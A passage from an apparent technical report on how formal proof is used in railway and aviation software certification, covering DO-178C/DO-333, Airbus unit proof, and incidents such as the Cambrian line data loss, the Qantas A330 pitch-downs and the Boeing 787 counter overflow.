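RATP began a similar project in 2016 for a train-control system in which equipment from different suppliers has to work together. Some safety constraints on that equipment rested only on expert review, because the suppliers would not share their reasons with one another. Bonvoisin thought that software safety was by then almost under control, but that the safety of whole systems was far from it.

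### The speed restrictions lost on the Cambrian line

Trains on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales have run without lineside signals since 2011. A control centre at Machynlleth radios each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. In October 2017 seven temporary speed restrictions disappeared from these messages. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traces the cause.

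All seven restrictions protected level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. Signallers entered the restrictions in a subsystem called GEST, which passed them to the radio block centre, the computer that issues permissions to trains. Restarts, which happened ten to twelve times a year, erased the restrictions from the radio block centre's memory, so GEST had to send them again each time.

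On the night of 19 October the radio block centre restarted, and GEST did not send the restrictions. One strand of its program, the Operation thread, had failed, probably because of a corrupted database. RAIB could not be certain, because the logs from that night were overwritten while staff restored the service. The thread also updated the signallers' screen, which kept showing all seven restrictions as active. The signallers' procedure was to check the screen against a printed list, and the two matched.

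Three trains ran the next morning before anyone noticed a problem. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Its driver reported a fault, and nobody was hurt.

The radio block centre had to meet SIL 4, but GEST was only a SIL 2 system, so the supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check as part of the safety design. Suppose that the transfer fails once in 10,000 restarts and that the check misses one in 1,000 of those failures. If the two failures are independent, both happen once in ten million restarts. If one fault causes both, the check gives no protection and the rate remains one in 10,000.

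Nobody had written down that the transfer and the display had to be independent. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements for a team in Spain and did not mention separate data paths. The safety analysis required the screen to always match the data in the radio block centre, but the test assigned to that requirement, number 27, could not show whether GEST met it.

The evidence for approval was a hazard log, validation tests and safety reports. The case for GEST rested largely on its similarity to a version still in development for a French high-speed line. Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, objected that it had not seen an independent assessment of the French version, and gave this objection its most serious grade. It dropped the objection after reading a review by the French railway SNCF. The French project later moved its speed restrictions to memory that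 survives a restart, which removed the weakness there, but the Cambrian line kept the older design. RAIB concluded that a rigorous safety case for GEST as a product would probably have exposed the problem. It recommended that Network Rail, which owns the line, tell suppliers what safety evidence it expects and keep that evidence traceable throughout a project.

RAIB's account of the approval mentions no mathematical proof. It uses the phrase "formal methods of verification and validation", but that phrase refers to the ordered stages of development in EN 50128.

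A proof that GEST's code met its written requirements would not have revealed that the requirement for independence was missing. It might still have exposed the fault, because the written requirements did include continual updating of the screen, which a dead thread makes impossible. But the B method covers only sequential code that runs without interruption, and a proof of that code could easily have rested on the assumption that the database was readable. A sound analysis for run-time errors that allowed the database to return anything could have produced a warning that the thread might stop.

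The result with PERF would also have depended on that assumption. An engineer could have used PERF to try to prove that the radio block centre holds every restriction on the signallers' list whenever trains may run. If the model of the surroundings allowed corrupted records, the solver could have found a sequence much like the events of 19 October, but otherwise the proof could have succeeded. OVADO would not have helped, because it checks data that engineers prepare before a system enters service, and signallers entered these restrictions afterwards.

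A system-level argument like the one for New York had the best chance of exposing the fault. To complete it, someone would have had to state and justify the premise that a failed transfer always shows on the screen. But Ansaldo's analysts had already considered the danger of a wrong display in their hazard log and still missed the shared thread.

GEST is graded SIL 2. Under the current standard, EN 50716, proof is only "recommended" at that level, so a supplier could omit it without explanation.

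### The collision on the Tsuen Wan line

At about 3 a.m. on 18 March 2019, two trains collided at a crossover near Central station in Hong Kong during a trial of new signalling for the Tsuen Wan line. Neither carried passengers. One driver had minor leg injuries, according to the South China Morning Post's *Commuters face another day of MTR service delays*.

The new system had a main trackside controller and two backups, and control had just passed from the main controller to the second backup. Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD, 2019) found that the contractor had made a programming error while correcting the software, so the second backup did not set up its data for the crossover when it took control. Without those data, the train protection system could not stop two trains from entering the crossover at the same time.

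The operator, MTR, held its own inquiry and blamed the contractor, Thales, for three software errors. The government criticised MTR for relying too heavily on Thales, as Denise Tsang reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

In its statement of the cause, EMSD mentions neither a proof nor the safety evidence on which the trial went ahead. Thales had used Prover Certifier in Paris, but that is no reason to assume it did so in Hong Kong. Because the system was still on trial, the collision does not show that a complete set of approval evidence was wrong.

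The property that failed, that two trains must never occupy a crossover together, is the kind that PERF and other model-checking tools can prove. Whether a proof by k-induction would have caught the error depends on the initial state it started from. If the engineers had started with a main controller whose crossover data were already in place, the proof could have succeeded without revealing the fault. To catch it, they would have needed to include the moment when the second backup takes over and let the program set up the data itself.

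OVADO could have checked the crossover's entry in the configuration files, but that entry may well have been correct, since the error EMSD identified was in the program. A system-level argument would have included the premise that every backup has the data for every crossover before it takes control. Someone would then have had to prove or test that premise for the actual software.

The error entered the software while the contractor was correcting it, so a proof of the earlier version would not have protected against it unless someone had repeated the proof on the new version.

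## Airbus unit proof and aviation's formal methods supplement

Aviation's software standard sets objectives and mostly leaves developers to decide how to meet them, whereas European railway suppliers choose from graded lists of techniques. The American industry body RTCA publishes the aviation standard as DO-178, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent as ED-12. Under the 1992 version, DO-178B, testing was the only ordinary way to check a compiled program. DO-178C followed in December 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets developers replace some of those tests with proof. By then Airbus had persuaded the authorities to accept such a replacement on the A380.

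### Levels, objectives and tests

Engineers first work out what would happen if each system on the aircraft failed, then give its software a level from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure would not affect safety. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues) reports that Airbus's fly-by-wire, warning and communication software is typically Level A to C, while its maintenance software is usually D or E. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) counts 66 objectives that Level A software had to meet under DO-178B.

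Many of the objectives concern verification, which means checking that the output of each development stage agrees with its input. A high-level requirement might be that the program never enters a certain error state, and a low-level one might state what a function must compute from its inputs. People review the requirements, design and source code, but under DO-178B they had to check the compiled program by running it. They derived the tests from the requirements and included both normal and abnormal inputs.

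For structural coverage at Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, a criterion known as MC/DC. If a decision requires two conditions to be true, three tests are enough: one with both true, and one with each false in turn.

Joyce points out that DO-178B is not itself a safety standard, because developers take the system requirements, including those for safety, as given. A program can meet every objective and still endanger an aircraft if a requirement is wrong.

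Verification had reached about 70% of development costs at Airbus by 2018, and the company turned to proof largely to reduce that share.

### How Airbus got credit for unit proof

DO-178B briefly mentioned formal methods as an "alternative method" and left each applicant to convince the authority that formal methods deserved credit. Developers complained to RTCA and EUROCAE that nobody had objective criteria for judging a project that used them.

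Airbus published its first experiments with proof in 1999. From 2002 its engineers used Caveat, a proof tool for C programs, in place of unit tests. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, by Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, describes its use on one critical application of the A380. Airbus changed only two parts of its development process, the detailed design stage and the checking of individual functions. It later used unit proof on parts of the critical software of the A400M military transport and the A350 airliner.

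The authorities had good reason to hesitate, because unit tests run the compiled code, whereas Caveat analyses the source. Airbus therefore also examined the object code, including the effects of compiler settings, to show that the proved properties still held in the compiled code. The other difficulty was coverage, since a proof gives no information about behaviour that the proved properties don't describe. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, reports that Airbus addressed this by showing, through proof and review, that its set of properties was complete.

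Joyce, who helped draft the later supplement, had the impression that persuading the authorities over the A380 was not trivial. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, say only that Airbus worked with the authorities to get the alternative authorised.

### What DO-333 requires

The committee that revised DO-178B first met in March 2005 and gave formal methods their own subgroup. In that subgroup, future applicants Airbus and Dassault Aviation wrote the rules with tool vendors, NASA and the two main certifiers that would judge their applications, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

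The supplement applies only if a developer wants credit for formal analysis. It defines a formal method as "a formal model combined with a formal analysis". The model must be in a notation whose grammar and meaning have exact mathematical definitions. Both source code and object code can qualify.

The analysis must be sound, and the developer must justify this for each method. Joyce worried about how to do this, because errors can enter through the logic, the tool, any rules that engineers add or their assumptions about the subject. He did not know what an authority should accept as objective evidence. The soundness requirement also excludes some useful tools. A program that searches only the first hundred steps of a system's behaviour may find many faults, but the developer can't claim credit for it as proof that there are none.

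Developers must describe and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver. They must also check whether each formal statement is a "conservative representation" of the informal requirement behind it, meaning that anything true of the formal version is also true of the informal one.

Joyce gives the example of a power supply in which inputs x and y each switch the power on and z switches it off. An engineer simplifies the model by leaving out y. In the simplified model, one can prove that once z has switched the power off, it stays off until the next x. This is false of the real system, where y could also switch it on. A conservative model without y would have to allow the power to come on at any moment. It would be less informative, but nobody could use it to prove something false about the real system. Joyce finds it unclear how a developer should demonstrate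 that a model is conservative when the original description is a paragraph of English.

DO-333 also adds an objective that tested software does not have to meet. If developers prove properties of the source code, they must show that those properties still hold in the object code, which is called property preservation. One way is to restrict the programming language and compiler settings so that engineers can trace each piece of object code back to its source. *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (Moy, 2017) proposes another way for SPARK, a language for provable software that Moy's employer, AdaCore, sells. SPARK can turn the proved conditions into checks that run with the program. If the compiler had mistranslated the code, one of these checks would very probably fail during integration tests, so testing would supply part of the evidence for the proof.

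### What replaces structural coverage

DO-333 has four activities that do for proofs what structural coverage does for tests:

| Activity | What the developer must show |
| --- | --- |
| Complete coverage of each requirement | The proof covers every case, and each of its assumptions holds |
| Completeness of the set of requirements | There is a required output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output |
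| Unintended dataflow | The outputs depend only on the inputs that the requirements allow |
| Dead or extraneous code | All the code traces back to a requirement |

Engineers can check that requirements are complete, meaning that the listed cases leave no gap, but only for the inputs they have thought of. The requirements for a fuel pump might give a command for every fuel level and still be wrong because the command should also have depended on temperature. Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements. Under the draft that Brown and colleagues described, a developer who could not demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage.

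Developers must look for extraneous code by review or non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that no practical tool can find all the code that will never run, so any tool claimed to do so would be unsound. Human reviewers can miss such code too. Unreachable code is easier to detect with testing, because coverage figures show it as lines that never ran. Joyce feared that without a practical substitute, developers who used proof might run almost as many tests as before.

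The drafting group also saw no practical way to add up partial coverage from proofs and tests, so a developer had to choose either proof or testing for each component. Airbus applied this rule to individual functions, and a configuration file records whether engineers prove each function or test it to the coverage its level requires.

### One C function, step by step

Brahmi and colleagues apply Airbus's second process, which uses a newer proof tool, Frama-C, instead of Caveat, to a real function. The function belongs to the software for a device that copies data without occupying the processor. Other parts of the program call it to check whether a transfer has finished. It reads a 32-bit status register in which one bit means "busy" and another means "error".

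During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements as a contract. In words, it is:

```
Read the status register exactly once.
If the busy bit is set, return BUSY.
If the busy bit is clear and the error bit is set, return ERROR.
If both bits are clear, return OK.
```

Because the contract is in a formal notation, it is unambiguous and verifiable, as DO-178 requires of low-level requirements. A tool checks that the contract leaves no case out, which contributes to the completeness of the set of requirements. The two bits allow four combinations; the BUSY case covers two and the other cases cover one each. A person still has to check that the contract matches the high-level requirements.

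A programmer then writes the code, which in simplified form is:

```
status = channel->SR;
if (status & 4)        result = BUSY;
else if (status & 16)  result = ERROR;
else                   result = OK;
return result;
```

The expression `status & 4` picks out the busy bit, and `status & 16` picks out the error bit.

The proof tool works backwards from the result. In the busy case, it must show that `result` is BUSY whenever the busy bit is set. The program can reach its last line by three routes, but it takes the ERROR and OK routes only if the busy bit is clear. When the bit is set, only the third route remains, and there `result` is BUSY. The tool proves the other cases the same way, without human help. Together, the proofs show that the source code complies with its low-level requirements, and they cover each requirement completely.

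Suppose the programmer had written `status == 4` by mistake. Tests with the register at 0, 4 and 16 would all pass and would give full structural coverage, even by the MC/DC criterion, because each decision has only one condition. But if the busy and error bits are both set, the register holds 20, and the faulty program returns ERROR when it should return BUSY. A thorough tester might try 20, but the coverage target would not require it. A proof has to cover all 4.3 billion values of the register, so an attempt to prove the faulty program correct would fail.

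The hardware can change the register at any moment, so the contract allows the function to read it only once. A function that read it twice could combine the busy bit from one moment with the error bit from another. The tool models each access to the register as an entry in a list and proves that the list contains a single read. The list would also include any stray write, which matters for this device because writing a 1 to the error bit clears it. To meet the objective on unintended dataflow, a separate tool compares the flow of data through the code with the design.

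The proof assumes that `channel` points to valid memory. Airbus checks such assumptions with Astrée, an abstract interpretation tool that analyses the whole program for run-time errors such as invalid memory accesses and overflows. A person must still look for unreachable code. If the programmer had added another test of the busy bit inside the final `else`, the code guarded by that test could never run, but the proof would still succeed.

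The remaining step is property preservation, for which Airbus planned to use CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program prescribes.

None of these steps would expose a mistake about the hardware. The contract gets the positions of the two bits from a description that engineers write from the device's data sheet. If both the description and the code had the busy bit in the wrong place, the proof would succeed, but the function would fail on the real device.

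### The tests that remain

Brown and colleagues wrote that testing would always remain mandatory and would be the main way to verify the executable code, because formal analysis could not yet replace all testing at this level. Souyris and colleagues, several of whom also belonged to the drafting group, wrote that the software had to be run on the real hardware to show that the two work together. Airbus also tends to develop flight-control computers and their software almost from scratch for each new aircraft, so software tests help to find defects in the hardware. The Airbus engineers saw this as a reason not to cut testing to the bare minimum.

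Integration tests also catch mismatches between functions. For example, a caller might handle ERROR as if the transfer had finished normally, even though both functions satisfy their own contracts. Unit proof misses this because it checks each function without using the actual behavior of the functions it calls. In 2009 Airbus was researching proofs over groups of functions but had not yet worked out how to argue coverage for them.

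High-level requirements at Airbus were written in ordinary language, which a proof tool could not analyze, so engineers checked them by testing. They also used tests to check timing and the use of the hardware.

| Check | For a C function that Airbus proves |
| --- | --- |
| Unit tests | Replaced by proof |
| Structural coverage | Replaced by the four activities |
| Review of the code against its low-level requirements | Dropped |
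| Check that compilation preserves the proved properties | Added |
| Integration tests against the high-level requirements | Kept, but somewhat reduced |

Airbus thus dropped much the same tests as Matra had on line 14, but it kept more of its integration tests.

### Unit proof on a larger scale

Airbus wanted its new process to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues wrote that it had not reached this target. They were confident of a 50% gain on the first two projects but had no definite measurements yet.

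A year later, Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues reported on three new products in *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (2019). Engineers had proved 98.5% of the products' 3,315 C functions and tested the other 50 or so. They also tested 230 assembly-language routines, which the proof tool could not handle. Only 75 functions needed someone to guide the tool through part of a proof. For 336 functions, engineers had to write loop invariants, conditions that stay true each time the program goes round a loop. Airbus had made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it developed in-house, and the authority had accepted the project plans.

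The slides also report that some programmers wrote the code before the contract. This weakens the evidence because an engineer who derives a contract from finished code may copy the code's mistakes into it, and the proof will then show only that the code matches a contract with the same mistakes. Airbus proposed stricter process checks and better checklists for reviewers.

All these figures come from Airbus. Moy and Ledinot also mention that nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B came out in 1992. But the developers of most of that software had relied on tests, so the record cannot show that proof does better. It also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements.

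### Dassault's proofs about abnormal inputs

Dassault Aviation instead used proof to show that the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets copes with abnormal inputs. Engineers design this software as diagrams, and a tool generates C code from them in units of about 50,000 lines. The diagrams contain a few hundred assertions, most of which require a value to stay within a certain range, for example so that a library function never receives an argument it cannot handle.

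An abstract interpretation tool starts with the permitted range of each input and works out the range of every value that depends on it. This proved about 85% of the assertions. Ranges alone are sometimes too crude to prove an assertion. For example, a program might compute x times x, where x lies between −2 and 3. A simple tool that multiplies the two ranges as if they belonged to different numbers gets a range of −6 to 9, so it cannot rule out a negative result, although a square is never negative. Dassault's engineers passed the remaining assertions to theorem provers, which can use such facts.

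Moy and Ledinot call this work experimental and present it as a replacement for robustness testing. Their account suggests, however, that the proofs strengthened an existing manual analysis and did not replace tests Dassault had been running. Its engineers had been justifying internal assertions by hand because Dassault had found that testing what happens when an assertion fails would be costly and inconclusive.

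An expert needed about a month to set up the analysis. The proofs then saved about a month of work on each new release, because engineers could rerun them instead of repeating the manual analysis. As with RATP's proofs of its suppliers' software, a single release brought no net saving.

EASA has been cautious about relying on such proofs alone. In guidance on run-time errors, it recommends that developers of Level A and B software consider protection that works while the program runs, because static analysis by itself "may not be appropriate". EASA also accepts in this guidance that formal methods may improve detection of these errors.

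### NASA's worked examples

After DO-333 came out, NASA expected developers and authorities to need more help applying it. In 2012 the agency commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to prepare examples. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* describes the three resulting studies of a two-channel flight guidance system, which calculates the pitch and roll commands that keep an aircraft on its intended path.

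Each study used a different family of methods. Coggle's *Formal Methods*, a set of anonymous notes that seems to summarise the report, pairs them with stages of development as follows:

| Method | Part of the system | Objectives addressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem proving | Synchronisation of the two channels | Those for high-level requirements |
| Model checking | Logic that selects the mode of one channel | Those for low-level requirements |
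| Abstract interpretation | Control laws | Those for source code |

DO-178's objectives for the two requirements stages include consistency and compliance with the previous stage. Its objectives for source code include accuracy and consistency, and proofs that a program has no overflows or similar errors count toward meeting them.

The studies were illustrations rather than a complete certification effort, so no authority had to decide whether the evidence was good enough for a real aircraft.

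### Checking the proof tools

A faulty proof tool could accept a faulty program, so developers must qualify any tool whose results they do not check by other means. DO-178B distinguished development tools, which can put errors into the software, from verification tools, which can only fail to find them. Proof tools are verification tools, which had light qualification requirements. Souyris and colleagues explain that, in practice, engineers chose representative cases and checked that the tool gave the expected answers. Airbus qualified Caveat under these rules, so its certification credit for proof depended partly on tests of the prover. The rules required much less checking than RATP carried out on Atelier B.

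DO-330, DO-178C's separate document on tools, sets five qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. A compiler or code generator for Level A software needs TQL-1 if the developer relies on its output without checking it. A verification tool, such as a prover, normally needs only TQL-5, but it needs TQL-4 for Level A or B software if the developer also uses its results to justify dropping some other check.

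According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, developers had rarely put formal methods tools through qualification, and NASA, with the FAA's encouragement, commissioned research from 2014 to 2016 on whether qualifying them was feasible.

In 2026, CompCert became the first compiler to be qualified for credit of this kind. Its developers announced in March that it had qualified for use on a new multi-function computer for the ATR 42 and 72 regional turboprops. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) states that a developer can use the compiler as evidence of property preservation, even when it optimises the code, and can then replace some tests of the object code with proofs about the source. AbsInt sells CompCert, and its announcement does not state how many tests the ATR project avoided.

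### Recognition and use

EASA and the FAA both now recognise DO-333. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) lists it among the documents a developer can follow to show compliance, and EASA kept the technical content as close as was practical to the FAA's circular of the same number. Neither authority requires developers to use proof. A developer may also propose another method, but must then show that it is equally safe and get approval for each product.

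A company that had an approved process under DO-178B may continue to use it for new software. If the process includes formal methods, EASA must have accepted it on an earlier certified project. The company cannot then declare that the software satisfies DO-178C. A firm such as Airbus could therefore have kept replacing tests with proofs without using DO-333, which makes the supplement's influence hard to measure.

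In 2017, five years after DO-333's adoption, Moy wrote that no certification project had yet acknowledged using it. He attributed this to a lack of general consensus about how to apply the supplement. His company was offering a detailed process to fill that gap and had discussed it with the FAA and EASA.

There has been some progress since then, but nobody seems to have published a count of projects that have claimed credit under DO-333. The best-documented users are closely connected. Airbus made unit proof mandatory for its own new avionics. By 2018 it planned to extend the process to the ATR computer for which AbsInt later qualified CompCert. Airbus owns half of ATR, and Airbus engineers guided the qualification.

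## Aircraft failures and the errors a code proof would not catch

Moy and Ledinot stated that nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since 1992. This leaves out accidents in which the software met a bad requirement, although they note that errors in software already in use tend to lie in the requirements. It also leaves out correct programs on faulty hardware, accidents that injured people without killing anyone, and faults that engineers found in time. The claim depends on someone having looked for such faults, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau noted in *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) that nobody had systematically evaluated how software design problems contribute to flight-control incidents.

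The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, later became the hardest test of the claim. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. The software was behaving as its requirements specified, so this does not contradict the claim. But Boeing disclosed in 2019 that the aircraft's display software did not meet a requirement to warn pilots when two such sensors disagreed. The warning worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning among the factors that contributed to the first crash. If the display's programmers had a correct requirement and coded it wrongly, the claim is no longer true. If the requirement was already garbled when they received it, the claim may still hold, but only in a narrow technical sense.

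Three other events involved no deaths but show more clearly which errors a proof could catch. As far as the public record shows, nobody had formally proved the software functions involved in any of them, so they are not examples of proof failing.

### Two data spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth abruptly pitched nose-down while cruising at 37,000 feet. It pitched down again, less sharply, under three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

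The aircraft had three air data units. Each sent the flight-control computers its own reading of the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too high, the aircraft may stall, so the computers lower the nose. Two minutes before the first pitch-down, unit 1 began to send brief false readings, or spikes, without marking them as invalid.

For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three readings, so a single extreme value did no harm. For angle of attack, they used the average of units 1 and 2, because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft and could both be wrong in a sideslip. The computers compared all three readings 25 times a second. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected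 that unit for the rest of the flight.

The weakness was in what happened when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computers then accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without checking them against the third. Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down as follows, with unit 2 reading a correct 2.3° throughout:

| Time since the first spike began | Unit 1 | Angle the computers used |
| --- | --- | --- |
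| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | Spike | 2.3°, from memory |
| Spike ends, within 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, a second spike | About 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |

At 26° the computers treated the aircraft as close to a stall and moved the elevators 10° nose-down. The captain's stick had no effect for nearly two seconds.

The ATSB concluded that unit 1 had probably been labelling one measurement's value as another. The bit that stands for 45° in an angle-of-attack message stands for 32,768 feet in an altitude message. An altitude of 37,000 feet, read as an angle, is therefore 37,000 ÷ 32,768 × 45°, or about 50.8°, which is close to the 50.6° value. Investigators never found out why the unit mixed up its data. They thought a software bug unlikely and suspected a marginal weakness in the hardware.

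Airbus had added the 1.2-second memory late in development. In December 1991, a test flight showed that the earlier design could reject a correct sensor when the two on the other side were wrong. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, then repeated its safety assessment, simulations and tests. The assessment included the danger that a false reading could cause a pitch-down the crew could not counteract. But it listed only one cause, two units failing together, and put the chance of that below one per billion flight hours. Airbus believed the algorithm could handle any fault in a single unit.

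The fault therefore lay in the requirements and in a mistaken belief about how the hardware could fail. One written requirement was that the aircraft should behave acceptably if a single reading rose or fell steadily, but none covered repeated spikes. Airbus had written the functional requirements in a graphical language with formally defined symbols, and a tool generated much of the code from them. A proof that the code matched this specification would have succeeded without making the aircraft any safer.

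Trying to prove a broader property, that false data from one unit can never cause a nose-down command, might have exposed the fault. If an engineer had let unit 1 send any value in each sample, a model checker could have found the sequence in the table without anyone having to think of spikes, since the memory period is only 30 samples long. But if the engineer had allowed only the failures on the manufacturer's list, the proof would have succeeded despite the fault. DO-333 later required developers to justify their assumptions, but that rule would have helped only if somebody had doubted the list.

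The ATSB was less hopeful, and thought that spikes a specific time apart were probably beyond the automated safety analysis of the day, which worked from known and fairly simple failure modes. It also doubted that a general requirement to withstand any failure of one unit would have led to more testing, because Airbus thought it had already covered such failures. That doubt is fair for testing, where someone has to pick the cases, but it applies less to a proof with unrestricted inputs.

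Airbus's simulators could have reproduced the fault if given the right pair of spikes. Random fault injection, in which testers corrupt a system's data or memory, might also have found it, though perhaps not quickly. In 2006 the same air data unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft, with false stall warnings over 30 minutes but no effect on the flight path. The ATSB thought the designers could probably have found the problem by working through every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially in the transitions between modes. That would have been a large job for the whole flight-control system, but a reasonable one for a small change to a critical part of it.

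Even after the accident, the design met the regulators' limit for a "hazardous" failure. The fleet had flown 28 million hours with one such event, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours, though this was well above Airbus's own target of one per billion hours. The accident falls outside Moy and Ledinot's claim on any reading, because nobody died, the code did what its designers intended, and Airbus had developed the original software under DO-178A, the standard before DO-178B.

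### A counter that runs out after 248 days

In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to switch off all electrical power on their Boeing 787s at least once every 120 days. According to the directive (Federal Register, 2015), a software counter in each generator control unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had started up together, they would all enter this mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. Boeing had found the problem in laboratory testing.

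The FAA did not give the counter's size or speed, but the figure of 248 days suggests them. A signed 32-bit counter overflows after 2³¹ ticks. At 100 ticks a second:

2³¹ ÷ 100 ≈ 21,474,836 seconds

21,474,836 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 248.55 days

An unsigned 32-bit counter has twice the range, so it would give the same answer at 200 ticks a second. The 120-day interval left a margin, since an airline that missed one power-down would have reached only 240 days.

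An overflow proof can exclude this kind of error. At each tick the program adds 1 to the counter, and the proof tool must show that the result still fits in 32 bits. For a signed counter, that means showing that the old value was at most 2,147,483,646. Nothing in the program guarantees this, so the proof fails. An abstract interpretation tool would also detect the problem, by tracking the range of values the counter could hold. The range would grow from 0, to 0 to 1, to 0 to 2. The tool would then jump to the full range so that the analysis could finish, and warn that the next addition might overflow.

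The engineer could then use a 64-bit counter, which would last nearly three billion years at 100 ticks a second, or write code that handles the counter wrapping round to its start. The engineer could also assume that nobody leaves the aircraft powered for more than 248 days. The proof would then succeed, but under DO-333 the developer would have to justify the assumption, and the obvious justification is a maintenance rule much like the one the FAA had to impose. If the counter was unsigned, some tools would give no warning unless the engineer turned that warning on, because the C language defines what happens when an unsigned number wraps round.

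The fault was in the code, or in the detailed design if the design had set the counter's size. An overflow check works in either case because it doesn't rely on a specification.

Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding this fault. The line that adds 1 runs within the first second, so structural coverage is complete 248 days before the failure. A tester who suspects the problem can set the counter close to its limit and wait a few seconds. Hazard analysts could have started from the effect and asked what might stop all four main units at once. Having four units protects against a random breakdown in one, but not against a fault in identical software that started counting at the same moment in each.

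The permanent repair took longer. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave airlines a year to install new software in all six of each aircraft's generator control units. Once they had installed it, they could stop the compulsory power-downs.

### Corrupted data on the A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet. The American investigators' summary, reposted in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), describes smooth air and clear weather and lists 22 minor injuries. JustHelicopters' *Passengers sue Airbus after sudden altitude drop on JetBlue flight* reports that the aircraft dropped about 100 feet and that the pilots declared an emergency and diverted to Tampa.

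Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of a recent event had shown that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The same day, EASA's *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025) identified the affected part as version L104 of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC). Airlines had to replace or modify the computer to return to version L103+ before the next flight. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that operators of some 6,000 aircraft had to act over a weekend.

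Radiation can corrupt data when a particle strikes a memory chip and flips a stored bit. If a program has stored the number 2 and the bit worth 16,384 flips, it will read back 16,386. This can happen even if the program is correct. A proof about its source code normally assumes that a variable keeps its value until the program changes it, and a bit flip violates that assumption. The ATSB had already called such effects an ongoing risk before 2025, in its Qantas report, and had found no specific certification requirements for them.

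Radiation is a less certain cause of the JetBlue event than Airbus's announcement suggests. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, gives preliminary information that the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds and that this "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", when one computer hands control to another. The notice does not mention radiation. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers suing both companies allege JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot fault during switchovers, which no investigator has confirmed.

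EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, replaced the emergency order but kept its main requirement. It still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. EASA was concerned that an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, overstress the aircraft's structure.

It is also unclear what made L104 worse than its predecessor. Press reports described a return to older software, but the safety researcher Peter Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, pointed out that EASA had told airlines to "replace or modify" a computer. He suggested that the L104 hardware might be more sensitive to radiation, or that its software might act on certain internal states that the older version ignored, so that a flipped bit had a larger effect.

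According to Airbus, the fault lay in an assumption about the hardware, possibly made worse by a software change. If the passengers are right about switchovers, the fault may instead have been an ordinary error in the requirements or the code that a proof might have caught.

If Airbus is right, the most direct evidence would have come from fault injection, in which testers put a computer in a particle beam, or flip bits in its memory while it runs, and watch the elevator commands. They would need to test each new version this way, including during switchovers. Proof could also help if engineers stopped assuming that memory is reliable. They could let any one stored bit in the model change at any moment, and try to prove that the elevators never move beyond a safe limit. The proof would cover only the kinds of corruption in the model, so it would not cover a particle that upsets several bits.

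Engineers would have to use hazard analysis to decide what the computer should do once it detects bad data. On the Paris metro, the self-checking processor could stop the trains. On an airliner in flight, the computer has to pass control to another computer. If the BEA's preliminary information is right, the JetBlue aircraft probably pitched down during such a handover.

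## Common Criteria's highest levels: proof added to testing

Aviation and railway engineers mainly guard against accidents, but smart cards and secure operating systems must also withstand attackers who look for cases the designers missed. Governments certify such products under the Common Criteria, an international standard that replaced separate American and European schemes in 1999. At its two highest levels, developers must supply formal proofs. These proofs do not excuse them from any test, whereas Airbus and Matra could drop unit tests in exchange for theirs.

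### How an evaluation works

The developer first decides what to submit, which is called the target of evaluation. It may be a whole smart card, or only the software that keeps the card's applications apart. The developer then writes a security target, a document that lists the threats, the product's security functions and the assumptions about its surroundings, for example that administrators are trustworthy. To help buyers compare products, a government or industry group may write a protection profile, a common set of requirements for one type of product, and developers can base their security targets on it.

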